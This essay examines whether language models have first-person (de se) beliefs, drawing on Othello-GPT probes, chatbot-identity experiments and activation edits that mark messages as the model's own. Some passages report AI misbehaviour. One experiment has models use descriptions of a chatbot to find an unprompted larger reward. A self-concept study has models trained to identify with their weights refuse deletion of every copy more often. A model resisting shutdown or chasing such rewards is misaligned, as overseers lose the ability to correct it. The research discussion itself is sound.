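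Researchers can create conflicting representations by editing a network's activations. When Li and colleagues changed the represented colour of a disc at one layer, the next layer changed it back, presumably using activations they hadn't altered. After they repeated the change at later layers, the network stopped reversing it. The network briefly contained opposite representations of one square, but only one of them persisted.

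The comparison between "mine" and "I" doesn't extend to Perry's shopper, who had a third-person picture of himself and had to discover that he was the person in it. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and nothing in the experiments suggests that it has a picture of itself that it could fail to connect with "mine". It doesn't believe that it is the player with the black discs, so it can't be mistaken or ignorant about which player it is.

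The network does represent whose turn it is. Nanda describes that information as "I am playing white", but "White moves next" describes it equally well. Lee and colleagues use the labels "current" and "opponent" for the same representation, and their probes work just as well without a first-person word. The information about the turn connects "mine" with White, but it doesn't connect either with the network.

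*Mixture of Masters* also reports that chess models estimate how strong a player is. Even a model that does this might represent White as weak but fail to use that when predicting White's next move. It would then have failed to connect two representations of White, but it still wouldn't have made a mistake about itself.

Content that depends on a point of view is therefore not enough for *de se* belief. A photograph can show a tree to the left of the camera, but neither the photograph nor the camera believes anything about the camera. Unlike a photograph, Othello-GPT uses information that depends on its point of view to produce its output, but this doesn't require it to represent itself.

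There is a reasonable case for a weaker standard, on which a state counts as a *de se* belief if it represents things from the subject's own position and directly guides what the subject does. When a dog sees a ball coming towards it and gets out of the way, it seems natural to say the dog believes the ball is coming towards *it*. The dog may have no third-person picture of itself, so it may be unable to make the shopper's mistake. If *de se* belief required the ability to make that mistake, many animals and perhaps young infants would have no beliefs about themselves.

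Othello-GPT meets part of this standard, since "mine" represents the board from one player's position and guides the prediction of that player's move. But the dog's state concerns the same animal whose legs it moves, from one moment to the next, while the network produces a move for Black, then one for White, and has no lasting position of its own. Describing it as briefly each player in turn doesn't help explain its behavior. A chat model is a better candidate for the weaker standard, because its activations may mark some messages as its own throughout a conversation.

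## The model as a named system and as the speaker

A chat model usually has a name, and its training text may describe the system with that name. The model also speaks as "I". These two ways of representing one thing are the closest case so far to Perry's two ways of thinking of the shopper with the torn sack. Othello-GPT had a state for "mine" but no representation of itself to connect with that state. A chat model may have both and still not apply what it has learned about the named system to itself.

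### Reading about a chatbot and acting as it

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, illustrate the missing connection with a story about Brad Pitt. He wakes up with amnesia so severe that he doesn't know who he is, then reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine for a serious illness. He won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model could have detailed information about how developers test models of its kind but not use it, because it lacks the information that it is such a model.

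The researchers tested a simpler ability. They invented seven chatbots, each with its own habit. Pangolin answers in German, for example, and Aardvark responds to the name of a country with its international calling code. They fine-tuned several GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 models on descriptions of these chatbots, with no examples of the seven habits, then gave the models prompts containing a question and a chatbot's name. To answer as Pangolin, a model had to reply in German even though the prompt didn't mention German.

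When the training data repeated one sentence about each chatbot 300 times, the largest GPT-3 model scored at most 6 per cent. It had scored 2 per cent before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description instead, it scored 17 per cent. Some of the remaining errors may have occurred because the model lacked knowledge that a task required, such as Zimbabwe's calling code. But even the smallest models could learn to answer newly worded questions about what a chatbot did, and they were much worse at behaving as the chatbot would. A model could report that Pangolin answers in German and still answer in English when it was supposed to be Pangolin.

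In a harder version, the prompt referred to the chatbot by an alias such as "Latent's AI assistant". Some training documents said that a company called Latent had released Pangolin, and others said that Pangolin answers in German, but none said both. The best model scored 9 per cent. Pangolin is the bridge entity, so this is the same two-step problem that models failed when asked where Russ's spouse was born.

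Neither version reproduces Pitt's problem. The prompt specified which chatbot to be, by name or by description, so the model did not have to infer that it was that chatbot. Similarly, an actor who had read the newspaper could play Brad Pitt taking his medicine without believing he was Brad Pitt. These were also base models, not yet trained to follow instructions or speak as an assistant, so they may have had no settled first-person representation to connect with Pangolin.

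Another experiment from the same work shows that information about a named system can change a model's behavior without any belief of the form "I am Pangolin". The researchers gave LLaMA-7B up to 1 point for writing a positive film review and 10 points for writing in German, which the prompt never suggested. Models that had read about Pangolin replied in German 88 per cent of the time after 500 training steps. Models that had read only about the other chatbots never found the larger reward. After training, the first group tended to answer in German even when the prompt mentioned a different chatbot. The description of Pangolin had helped them find the behavior, but the rewards then reinforced it until it no longer depended on the name.

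### Telling a model which system it is

Researchers could run a test with real names because GPT-4o was available in two ways. On the public website, its hidden instructions apparently began by telling it that it was ChatGPT, but researchers using OpenAI's programming interface could leave that sentence out. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found that without that sentence, the model seemed not to know which system it was. When they asked it which version of Claude it was, it said it was Claude 2.0.

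GPT-4o had to write either "GPT" or "Gemini" after each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. In a second task, the words were pronouns such as "me" and "they". The table shows how often the model paired "GPT" with pleasant words and "Gemini" with unpleasant ones in the first task, and "GPT" with words like "me" and "Gemini" with words like "they" in the second.

| Instruction to GPT-4o | "GPT" treated as good | "GPT" treated as "me" |
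|---|---|---|
| None about its identity | 53% | – |
| It is ChatGPT | 94% | 98% |
| It is Gemini | 0.2% | 6% |

GPT-4o showed no preference between "GPT" and "Gemini" when it was given no identity. It favoured "GPT" when told its true identity and "Gemini" when told a false one. The results were similar when the rival was an invented model called Kingo, about which GPT-4o could have had no earlier opinion. Mentioning a system's name wasn't enough to make the model favour it, since "You are not ChatGPT" often strengthened the preference for the other system.

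This looks like the effect of an identity belief. GPT-4o had positive associations with "me", and the sentence "You are ChatGPT" let it apply them to "GPT". In the supermarket case, the transfer went the other way, since Perry already had a belief about a certain shopper and applied it to himself once he discovered that he was that shopper. Lehr and colleagues showed that associations with "me" could spread to a name, but not that a model would act on what it had read about the system with that name.

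GPT-4o may also have treated the sentence as an instruction to play a part. The researchers tried to rule this out by telling models to be neutral and unbiased, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference did not change. That seems inconclusive, because a model playing an impartial Gemini would still be playing Gemini. Choosing words for a list is also weak evidence of any kind of belief.

A model may have information about itself as "I" that it couldn't get by reading about the system with its name. Binder, Chua and colleagues found in *Looking Inward* (2024) that models trained to predict their own behavior in hypothetical situations predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. When further training changed how a model behaved, its predictions about itself changed too. A researcher could test whether such a model connects its two representations by asking, before and after the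 further training, what "you" would do and what the system with its name would do. If only the first answer changed, the model would have connected the new information only to "I".

### How the chat format marks a message as the model's own

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text. The software around the model inserts markers that divide this text into messages and label each with a role. System messages usually contain the developer's instructions, user messages contain what the person typed, and assistant messages contain the model's replies.

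In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a self-index, a difference in how a model represents a message that marks it as belonging to the model's own conversational role, the Assistant. They wrote 150 short, neutral descriptions without "I" or "you" and put each one into an Assistant message, a User message and a System message. The words were the same in all three, so any difference in the activations had to come from how the format marked the role.

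Let *D*(A,U) be the distance between the activations for the Assistant and User versions of a text, and let *D*(A,S) and *D*(U,S) be the other two distances. The researchers calculated

*R*(A) = *D*(U,S) ÷ ½[*D*(A,U) + *D*(A,S)],

and corresponding ratios for the User and System roles. *R*(A) is small when the User and System versions are close together and the Assistant version stands apart from both. If the first two are 1 unit apart and the third is 4 units from each, *R*(A) is 0.25 and the other ratios are both 1.6. A layer carried the self-index if *R*(A) was the smallest of the three ratios for at least 80 per cent of the 75 texts held back for testing.

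Of the 25 models from 14 developers, 13 had at least one such layer after the first third of the network. One layer is a lenient requirement, but Qwen3.8-27B carried the index at all 64 of its layers. In that model, the difference between an Assistant message and the others was as large in the last third of the message as in the first, whereas the difference between User and System messages had halved by then. The effect of changing one ordinary word in an introductory sentence, such as "hospital's" to "school's", faded to 39 per cent of its original size.

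A model may represent messages differently without being able to identify who wrote them. The researchers therefore asked each model who had written the message before the question, and offered "You (the AI assistant)", "The user" and "The system" as answers. Qwen3.8-27B chose "you" with a probability of 0.77 for Assistant messages and at most 0.07 for the others. A model counted as recognizing its own messages if it chose "you" for them at least 10 percentage points more often than for either of the other kinds.

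Seven models passed, and all seven were among the 13 with a self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, this would happen about 0.4 per cent of the time. That calculation treats the models as independent, which is doubtful because several share a developer. A model's classification also depended on the message's position in the conversation. In the main test, the message came first, which is unusual for a reply. Gemma-4-31B had no index and did not recognize its messages in that test, but it had an index and recognized them when they followed a user's request. In that position too, every model that recognized its messages had an index.

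Neither property was related to published scores on a test of graduate-level science. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B have the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but no index, so the index must come from training. Li and colleagues suspect the source is training in which a model acts as an agent and has to keep its own records separate from everything else it reads, but they have not tested this.

### The role and the author

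The researchers wrote the text of every Assistant message, so Qwen3.8-27B was factually wrong when it answered that it had written one. But the model has no other record of what it wrote earlier in a conversation. Someone reading her diary would likewise be unreasonable to deny writing a page that a skilled forger had inserted. The self-index follows the role that the chat format assigns, regardless of who wrote the words.

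Style may also give models a signal of authorship. According to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), a chat model assigns higher probability to text that its Assistant character would have written, even when the text appears outside a conversation. If someone put uncharacteristic text into an Assistant message, its style would conflict with the role, which marks the text as the model's own. Neutral descriptions like those Li and colleagues used would rarely produce this conflict.

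When Qwen3.8-27B answered without reasoning first, most of its apparent recognition of its own role depended on a formatting detail. The model's format puts an empty reasoning section into each earlier Assistant message. When the researchers removed this section, only 9 layers still carried the index on the message, and the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10. When the model reasoned first, it still identified 63 per cent of its messages as its own with the section removed.

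To test whether models use the index, the researchers exchanged part of the activations between the two versions of a text. At each layer they found the eight directions along which Assistant and User messages differed most. If *x* is the vector to change, *y* is the corresponding vector from the other version, and the columns of *B* are the eight directions, the new vector is

*x* + (*y* − *x*)*BB*ᵀ.

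This moves *x* to the position of *y* along those eight directions and leaves the rest of *x* unchanged. Removal replaces an Assistant message's values along these directions with the User values, and installation replaces a User message's values with the Assistant values. The last two columns of the table show how much of the difference between the first two figures each edit eliminated.

| Model | "You" for Assistant message | "You" for User message | Gap closed by removal | Gap closed by installation |
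|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 80% | 4% | 100% | 65% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 97% | 0% | 99% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% | 0% | 99% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99% | 0% | 97% | 52% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 41% | 9% | 130% | 126% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 24% | 5% | 90% | 103% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38% | 0% | 100% | 9% |

Removal almost eliminated recognition in every model, whereas changing eight random directions per layer moved the rate of "you" answers by no more than 15 percentage points. The edited models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two numbers with at least 93 per cent accuracy, so the edit changed who they treated as the message's author without damaging their ability to process its content. Installation was less reliable and had very little effect in GLM-5.3-Flash. The table also shows that recognition can be weak. EXAONE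 passed the test but did not identify about three quarters of its Assistant messages as its own.

### A game in which authorship matters but nobody asks about it

A model might use the index only when someone asks who wrote a message. To test this, Li and colleagues had models play a game in which one player, the setter, thinks of a secret number and the other tries to guess it. In one message, the writer claims to be the setter. If this is an Assistant message, the model is the setter and should reply "Go ahead". If it is a User message, the model should guess a number.

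In preliminary games, EXAONE and MiMo acted as the setter almost every time, whether the message had the Assistant or User role, so the researchers did not edit these two models. Both had claimed Assistant messages as their own more often than User messages when asked directly, but they didn't use that difference to decide how to play. The Qwen, gpt-oss and GLM models distinguished the two roles perfectly in their play.

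In every game, removing the index stopped gpt-oss-120b from acting as the setter. In gpt-oss-20b, with one version of the rules, removal reduced the share of games in which the model acted as the setter by 36 percentage points, and installation raised it by 72. The researchers report 18 such effects, two for each combination of model, mode and rules. Five were zero, and the rest went in the expected direction. In Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, removal ended the model's claims to have written Assistant messages but never changed its role in the game. The model may have had another way to identify the setter.

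Even so, the game resembles the supermarket case more closely than the direct question does. The model has the information that the writer of a certain message is the setter, but to play correctly it has to treat itself as that writer. In at least some of these models, changing a few directions in the activations makes the model play as though the description applied to someone else.

### What a model would have to discover

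The chat format marks the message from the start, so unlike Perry, a model in the secret game has nothing to find out. In a closer parallel, the model would begin with a third-person description of itself without knowing that the description was about itself.

Suppose several AI agents maintain a shared spreadsheet. One of them notices duplicate rows, sees from the log that agent 7 is adding them, and repeatedly messages agent 7 asking it to stop. The duplicates keep appearing because the agent sending the messages is agent 7. It has to learn that it is agent 7, and it would show that it had learned this by stopping the messages and correcting its own procedure.

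A model might have a credence of 0.95 that agent 7 is adding duplicates and a credence of 0.05 in "I am adding duplicates." These are coherent if its credence in "I am agent 7" is 0.10 or less, because the first two credences can differ by at most one minus the third. If evidence raises its credence in "I am agent 7" to 0.80, the largest coherent difference falls to 0.20. If its credence about agent 7 stays at 0.95, its credence in "I am adding duplicates" must then be at least 0.75.

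A researcher could test whether the model connects the description with itself by letting it find a row it has just added listed in the log under number 7. In comparison runs, the log would list that row under number 4. If the model corrected its own procedure only in the first case, it would have made the connection. The researcher should not just tell the model "You are agent 7", because it might take that as a part to play, as GPT-4o may have done.

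Both halves of the existing evidence would be relevant to the result. A model needs the self-index, or something like it, to treat the recent row as its own work, so removing the index from the message in which it added the row should prevent the discovery. But the index alone contains no information about numbers or names, so a model could recognize every message it had written in a conversation and still be unable to identify which system it was.

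### Whether "I" is more than another name

Perry and Lewis thought that cases like the shopper's reveal something about belief that ordinary Frege cases do not. Perry concluded that no name or description of himself could replace "I" in explaining why he stopped following the trail.

Lewis imagined two gods who know every proposition that is true of their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Lewis thought that each god could know all this without knowing which of the two he was. If that is possible, there is something to know that no ordinary proposition expresses. Lewis concluded that a belief represents the believer's position in the world as well as how the world is. Philosophers describe this position using centred worlds, which are possible worlds with one individual and one time marked.

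Stokke distinguishes essentialism, the claim that intentional action requires *de se* thoughts, from exceptionalism, the claim that *de se* thoughts require a departure from the usual theories of belief. One can accept essentialism and reject exceptionalism.

Cappelen and Dever (2013), in *The Inessential Indexical*, reject both. They argue that Perry has shown only that we can't always replace "I" with another term for the same person and still have a true explanation of an action. That holds for names too. If Lois rushes outside because she believes that Superman has landed, we can't explain her action by saying she believes that Clark Kent has landed, unless she also believes that Clark Kent is Superman. Nobody concludes that "Superman" is therefore a special kind of word. Magidor also calls the special status of *de se* attitudes a myth, and her main target is Lewis's claim that they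 require centred worlds.

The sceptics accept that thoughts about oneself have important features in common, but they think the features Perry noticed in first-person thoughts belong to thoughts in general. Morgan (2023) explains their view with the category of mammals native to Wyoming or France. These mammals all have warm blood, but only because all mammals do.

In *Action Without the First Person Perspective* (2017), Cappelen and Dever defend explanations of action that mention no indexical attitude. One such explanation might be that Perry turned the sack upright because he wanted Perry's sack to stop leaking and believed that turning it upright would stop the leak. One could object that he also had to believe "I am Perry". A sceptic can answer that Perry's beliefs about Perry had to be connected to his hand movements, but that this connection need not be a belief.

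José Luis Bermúdez replied to their arguments in *Understanding 'I'*, a book about the first person. According to Cappelen and Dever's review of the book, his argument starts from what it takes to reconstruct an agent's own practical reasoning. It is fair to demand such a reconstruction in the supermarket case, where Perry consciously realized something before he stopped, but less obviously fair when someone snatches her hand from a hot stove.

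The gods are a harder case for the sceptics than Lois is. Lois would stop being confused if she learned that Clark Kent was Superman, but the gods already know every identity that anyone can state without "I". A sceptic can deny that such gods are possible, or say that each god believes the relevant proposition in one way and fails to believe it in another, as referentialists say about Lois. The second answer keeps the usual theory of propositions, but it relies heavily on ways of believing and leaves unexplained why one of those ways is connected with action.

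In 2022 Perry rejected a common reading of his argument, writing that he had never claimed that an action requires a mental counterpart of the word "now". He meant that the word was essential for telling other people why someone had rushed off to a meeting. An animal's perceptions are already about what is happening around it at the time, so it needs no inner word for "I" or "here".

Experiments on the self-index can't show which of these views is right. An essentialist can regard the index as an indexical representation that the model needs in order to act as the setter. A sceptic can regard it as the connection between a description of one participant and the model's output. Both would expect the model to play differently without it. They would also agree that the agent with the spreadsheet can coherently blame agent 7, and not itself, until it accepts that it is agent 7.

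### Many copies and no body

When a waiter puts a beer in front of Perry, Perry learns something about the table and also that he himself has a beer within reach. Because he sees and reaches with the same body, the person he learns about by looking is the person who reaches for the beer, so he normally doesn't need to work out who that is.

A chat model's reply becomes part of the text it reads in that conversation, but not in other conversations. Thousands of copies may be running at once from the same weights, and different computers may produce successive replies in a single conversation. Suppose one copy says "I am talking to a doctor" while another says "I am not talking to a doctor". Both statements can be true if "I" refers to the running copy, but if it refers to the weights, the second is false, because the same weights are also being used in the conversation with the doctor.

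Two copies could even be in the middle of identical conversations. Like Lewis's gods, neither could tell which of the two it was. But this would make little practical difference, because both would respond to the same text in the same way, apart from random choices between words. Perry's ignorance mattered because the leak was in his own cart, and he had to look there to stop it.

On David Kaplan's theory of indexicals, which Perry adopts, the meaning of "I" is a rule that picks out the speaker. The rule works for people because we know what a speaker is, but for a chat model it leaves several candidates for the speaker. Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models to identify with different candidates, such as their weights, the current running process, or their preferences, in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. Each version learned from 1,200 short exchanges that defined what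 counted as the same self and when that self would end. The exchanges expressed no wishes or value judgments.

The researchers then asked whether an identical copy running elsewhere was the model itself, and whether the model would approve of being shut down if its work went to either that copy or an unrelated system that could do it equally well.

| Trained to identify with | Identical copy is "me" | Approves identical replacement | Approves unrelated replacement |
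|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original models) | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |

The versions that identified with their weights mostly accepted being shut down when the same weights would survive elsewhere. When a maintainer proposed deleting every copy of those weights, they refused 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. These answers look inconsistent if "I" refers to the running process, but they make sense if it refers to the weights. The scenarios were hypothetical, though, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once.

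It is also unclear whether the training changed what "I" refers to or only what the models say about it. If someone persuaded Perry that he was really his shopping list, his belief would be false, but his "I" would still refer to Perry. For a model, there may be no fact about what "I" refers to that is independent of what the model says. The original models almost always denied that a copy was "me", but a small amount of text was enough to reverse that answer.

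"I" may also refer to a character. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that a version of OLMo described itself in three incompatible ways, depending on how the request was framed. When the researchers asked it to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life in 24 of 25 attempts, with details such as waking to birdsong and jogging through a park. In an ordinary chat, it called itself an AI language model without consciousness in the human sense. The diary is false if "I" refers to the system in both cases, but if the diary's "I" refers to an invented narrator, the entry is fiction and doesn't contradict what the model said in the chat.

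*Who Put the I in AI?* argues that a system with a model of itself should know which descriptions are its own. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* holds that whatever self a chat model has is the Assistant character shaped by later training, which suggests where such knowledge might come from. A researcher could show OLMo its diary entry and its chat answer in one conversation and ask whether the same "I" is speaking in both. OLMo would contradict itself if it claimed both as its own and kept defending the jog in the park, but not if it said that the diary belonged to a character.

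## Which account of belief fits the cases

A model that calls David Guetta a DJ and his alias Jack Back an actor could fit any of several accounts of belief. It may have two coherent beliefs, as Pierre did about London, or fragmented beliefs, as Lewis did about the streets of Princeton. It may have one belief that its answers express unreliably, or no belief on the matter because its answers don't fit together well enough to express one. These accounts predict different behavior, so experiments can help decide between them. The same model may fit one account for aliases and another for languages.

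### Two beliefs about what the model takes to be two things

The case for two coherent beliefs is strongest when a system learned about each supposed thing separately, gives stable answers under each name, and doesn't accept that the two are the same thing. The system would then never discover by reasoning alone that it had to give up either belief.

Frege, Kripke and Perry defended versions of this account for people, and applying it to a language model extends their work. Ohmer and colleagues used Frege's notion of sense with translated questions, but to measure inconsistency rather than to excuse it.

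The closest thing to an artificial Pierre is Abby, a simulated toddler in a virtual world whom Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2024) imagine in *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science of the Mind*. Abby hears coyotes outside her grandmother's house at night and opens a mental file for whatever is making the noise. At the zoo the next day, she sees coyotes, takes them for a sweet kind of dog, and opens a second file. Someone who built Abby and her world could inspect both files. Oved and colleagues therefore see no point in asking whether she has "the belief that coyotes are monsters". They would just describe each file and what it stands for.

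This is good advice for people who study networks, since they can inspect the internal states too. But a list of Abby's files doesn't show whether she is coherent. That depends on whether anything in her links the files. Oved and colleagues also would not describe a language model this way. They argue that such models represent nothing, because they don't treat text as something people wrote to communicate. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein answer a similar objection by arguing that a capable model could form hypotheses about what sort of world would produce the text it reads, though they acknowledge that direct evidence of this is limited.

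The two-belief account would be wrong about Jack Back if the model accepted that he was Guetta but, in the same conversation, remained confident that only Guetta was a DJ. The account would also be doubtful if the model had no other information about Jack Back, since "actor" might then be only a guess.

### Separate bodies of belief in one system

Egan, Elga and Rayo developed fragmentation mainly to explain people, so the case for applying it to language models has to come from experiments designed for other purposes. The best example comes from Slocum and colleagues, who trained a model on a false law of gravity. The model used the law to solve problems but called it false when criticizing a text.

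The fragmentation account, like Elga and Rayo's tables, risks explaining nothing, because a researcher could posit a separate fragment for every question. To avoid this, the researcher has to say in advance which circumstances activate which fragment, then predict answers to new questions. If a separate body of belief guides a model's Chinese answers about Canada, it should affect answers to other questions besides the one about the capital.

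Fragmentation would be the wrong account if the circumstances made no difference, for example if the model gave the same mixture of "Ottawa" and "Toronto" in every language. A conflict that persisted when the model considered both answers together would also count against fragmentation, because both beliefs would then guide the model in the same circumstance. A defender could call the combined question a third circumstance with its own fragment, but then it is hard to see what evidence could count against the account.

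### One belief behind many answers

People also give inconsistent answers. Someone may say that rain is 60 per cent likely and then refuse a bet that would pay well if it rained. Her statement and her refusal may both be imperfect expressions of a single belief, and we don't usually conclude that she has two.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides the main evidence that this is often true of language models. Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher average result. Each case came with 16 prompts, three about how likely something was and 13 requiring a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or accept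 a bet.

Smolin and Wilder then tried to summarize a model's answers about each case in one number between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as its degree of belief. They inferred this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. They also restricted how the number could affect the answers, since a single number could otherwise encode almost anything. A stronger belief that a patient was ill, for instance, had to make the model more likely to recommend screening.

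Suppose a model's three probability answers suggest that its degree of belief in a patient's illness is 0.25. One prompt then tells it to screen anyone whose probability of illness is at least 20 per cent. Another offers a bet that gains 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point otherwise. A third says that missing an ill patient costs four times as much as screening a healthy one. Someone who cared only about the expected result would break even at 20 per cent in all three cases. If *z* is the degree of belief and *t* is the break-even point, one version of the model predicts

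log-odds of saying yes = *α* + *β* × (log-odds of *z* − log-odds of *t*),

where the log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The number *α* measures a general leaning towards yes, and *β* measures how sharply the model responds to differences in belief. For illustration, let *α* be 0 and *β* be 5. The log-odds of 0.25 is −1.10 and the log-odds of 0.20 is −1.39. The difference is 0.29, and multiplying it by 5 gives 1.44, which corresponds to an 81 per cent chance of a yes. If the bet gains only 2 points, the break-even point rises to 33.3 per cent and the predicted chance of a yes falls to 12 per cent. A model that regularly did the opposite, accepting the worse bet and refusing the better one, would not fit this description whatever its degree of belief.

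The formula predicted the strongest models' answers well. Concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, where 1 means the predictions put every pair of cases in the right order and 0.5 is chance. The predictions remained accurate for domains and kinds of decision that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the formula. Weaker models were much harder to predict. Giving each case a second number did not detectably improve the predictions, so the researchers had no reason to think the answers depended on two beliefs.

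In the best models, a single stated probability provided over 90 per cent of the predictive power of the full set of answers. This suggests that just asking a strong model for a probability can be a good way to measure its credence when applying the coherence bound, at least on questions like these.

Some apparent contradictions also turned out to be differences in how models expressed a belief. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision not described as a bet. The belief could be the same in both cases while the threshold for saying yes changed. The same explanation may apply to Qwen's answers about names in Marathi, since it ranked most pairs correctly but said yes too rarely.

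### What the 16 prompts did not vary

Smolin and Wilder varied how they asked the question but not how they presented its subject. In the prompts they published, the patient's profile and the player's name stay the same throughout. Pierre would pass such a test. One number could represent how pretty he thought the city was if he answered 16 questions about London in English, and a different number would work just as well for 16 questions about Londres in French. Only a test that combined the two sets would show that he needed both numbers. The second number may have failed to improve Smolin and Wilder's predictions because their prompts didn't present the same subject in different ways.

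The study also differs from the cases of aliases and translated questions in that its prompts contained the details of each case, so the models didn't have to recall facts about a particular person from their weights. The prompts also included an instruction to reason before answering, whereas those in RedirectQA required immediate answers. Both differences probably made it easier for the models to be consistent.

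An extended version could use a Werewolf transcript in which one player takes part under two names, Jamie and Robin, and behaves suspiciously only as Jamie. Some transcripts would make it obvious that they were the same player and others would hide it. The researcher would put all 16 questions about each name in separate conversations, and also ask how likely it was that Jamie was Robin. The accounts predict different results:

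| Account | One number predicts answers about Jamie | The same number predicts answers about Robin | Model accepts that Jamie is Robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coherent beliefs | Yes | No | No |
| Fragmented beliefs | Yes | No | Yes |
| One belief, unreliably expressed | Yes | Yes | Usually yes |
| No belief | No | No | No steady answer |

The one-belief account would fail if using a second number clearly improved the predictions once the names varied. If the model accepted that Jamie and Robin were the same person but gave opposite answers about them, the researcher would have to ask about both names in one conversation. Fragmentation would explain the conflict if it then disappeared, but if it persisted, the model would be incoherent.

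In another version of the one-belief account, the model gives answers it doesn't believe. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's varying answers might come from a stable goal, such as pleasing the user. This is possible, but showing it requires evidence of what the model believes apart from its answers, perhaps from a probe that has passed the tests for a belief-like representation. Without such evidence, someone could dismiss any conflict as insincerity.

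### When there may be no belief

In a post, Wilder imagines an agent so disordered that its response to one situation doesn't help us predict its response to another. He thinks such an agent can't really have beliefs. We could make any behavior look rational by attributing strange enough beliefs and desires, so attributing a belief is informative only if we compare the agent's behavior with what a rational agent would do. Being predictable isn't enough for having beliefs either, since we can predict how a stone will fall without supposing that it believes anything.

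Few models are as disordered as Wilder's agent, but a model might still lack a belief about a particular subject. Pythia may have believed that Guetta was a DJ while having no belief about Jack Back's occupation. If the answer "actor" disappeared with a small change in wording and had no effect on other answers, attributing a belief to Pythia would not help explain it.

Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish having representations from being disposed to act on them. They argue that language models have internal states that carry information about the world and affect what the models output. But a system with beliefs must also have fairly stable tendencies to act on them, and they consider it an open question whether language models do. They don't see it as a serious problem that many models can only produce text, because a person whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs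 and desires. They think instability may be a more serious problem, since slight changes to a prompt can make a model behave very differently.

Bogdan and Lindsey found a prior-entity slot that influenced answers to only some questions, so the slot may have held a representation but not a belief. If so, a conflict between that slot and another state would not be a conflict between beliefs.

Another reason to deny that models have beliefs is that they may only pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the view that language models resemble photocopiers or printing presses. A library can hold one book that calls Jack Back an actor and another that calls him a DJ without contradicting itself. One objection to the view is that models write new sentences, but Lederman and Mahowald reply that these could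 inherit their meaning from human text. They think novel reference, in which a model seems to use a new name for a new thing, is a more serious difficulty. Someone must have decided what the name refers to, and the model may have done so.

The view that there is no belief would lose support if a researcher could use a few of a model's answers to predict many others, including its decisions in untested situations. Smolin and Wilder could do this with their strongest models, although they acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still refuse to call the inferred number a belief. However, their weaker models were much less predictable, and most of the experiments on aliases, translation and reversal used small or old models. The case for belief may therefore be weakest for the models that provide most of the evidence of conflict.

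A stricter standard of coherence would not settle the matter. If a single contradiction ruled out belief, Lewis would have had no beliefs about Nassau Street. But his belief about which way the street ran explained where he pointed.

### Whether a language model ought to be coherent

Calling a model incoherent implies that it has violated a standard that applies to it. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she violates standards that apply to her, whereas a toaster is arational because no such standards apply to it.

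Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text is also arational, even if it represents the world. A false belief is defective just because it is false, whereas nothing is wrong with falsely imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant. The internal states of a purely predictive model serve to help it predict text. A false but simple picture of the world might do this better than a true one, and it would not be defective. They conclude that such states are not beliefs. On this view, Pythia did nothing irrational when it gave Guetta and Jack Back different occupations, and Othello-GPT has no beliefs about the board.

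Further training can change this. If people reward a model for truthful answers, its internal states can acquire the function of being true, and demands for coherence then apply to them. Hofweber and colleagues also mention connecting a model to a camera, or training it on text that people chose because it was true. They acknowledge that people can only reward what they believe to be true, so the link to truth may be less direct than it seems.

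One could object that this account makes too much depend on a model's history. Two developers could produce models with the same weights even if only one developer had rewarded truthfulness. The models would respond identically to everything, yet on this account only one would have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein would look instead at whether a model distinguishes truth from falsehood and uses the distinction.

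Hofweber and colleagues also propose measuring a model's credence in p by asking "Is it the case that p?" and dividing the probability of an affirmative answer by the combined probability of affirmative and negative answers. If a model gives "yes" and its equivalents a probability of 0.36, "no" and its equivalents 0.04, and evasive replies the rest, its credence in p is 0.36/0.40, or 0.9. The coherence bound can then be applied to these credences. But the measure would still need a correction for models that answer yes too easily, as Gemma-2-2b did, and Hofweber and colleagues restrict it to beliefs that a model reveals sincerely.

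There is a well-known argument that a system that aims at truth should have credences that obey the probability axioms. It uses the Brier score, which squares the difference between each credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false) and adds up the results, so lower scores are better. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better whatever the facts are.

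The credences that broke the coherence bound earlier illustrate this. They were 0.9 that a is F, 0.3 that b is F and 0.95 that a is b. One coherent alternative is 0.72, 0.48 and 0.76. The table gives the Brier scores for both sets in every possible situation:

| How things are | Incoherent credences | Coherent alternative |
|---|---|---|
| a is b, and it is F | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| a is b, and it is not F | 0.90 | 0.81 |
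| a is not b, and both are F | 1.40 | 0.93 |
| a is not b, and only a is F | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| a is not b, and only b is F | 2.20 | 1.37 |
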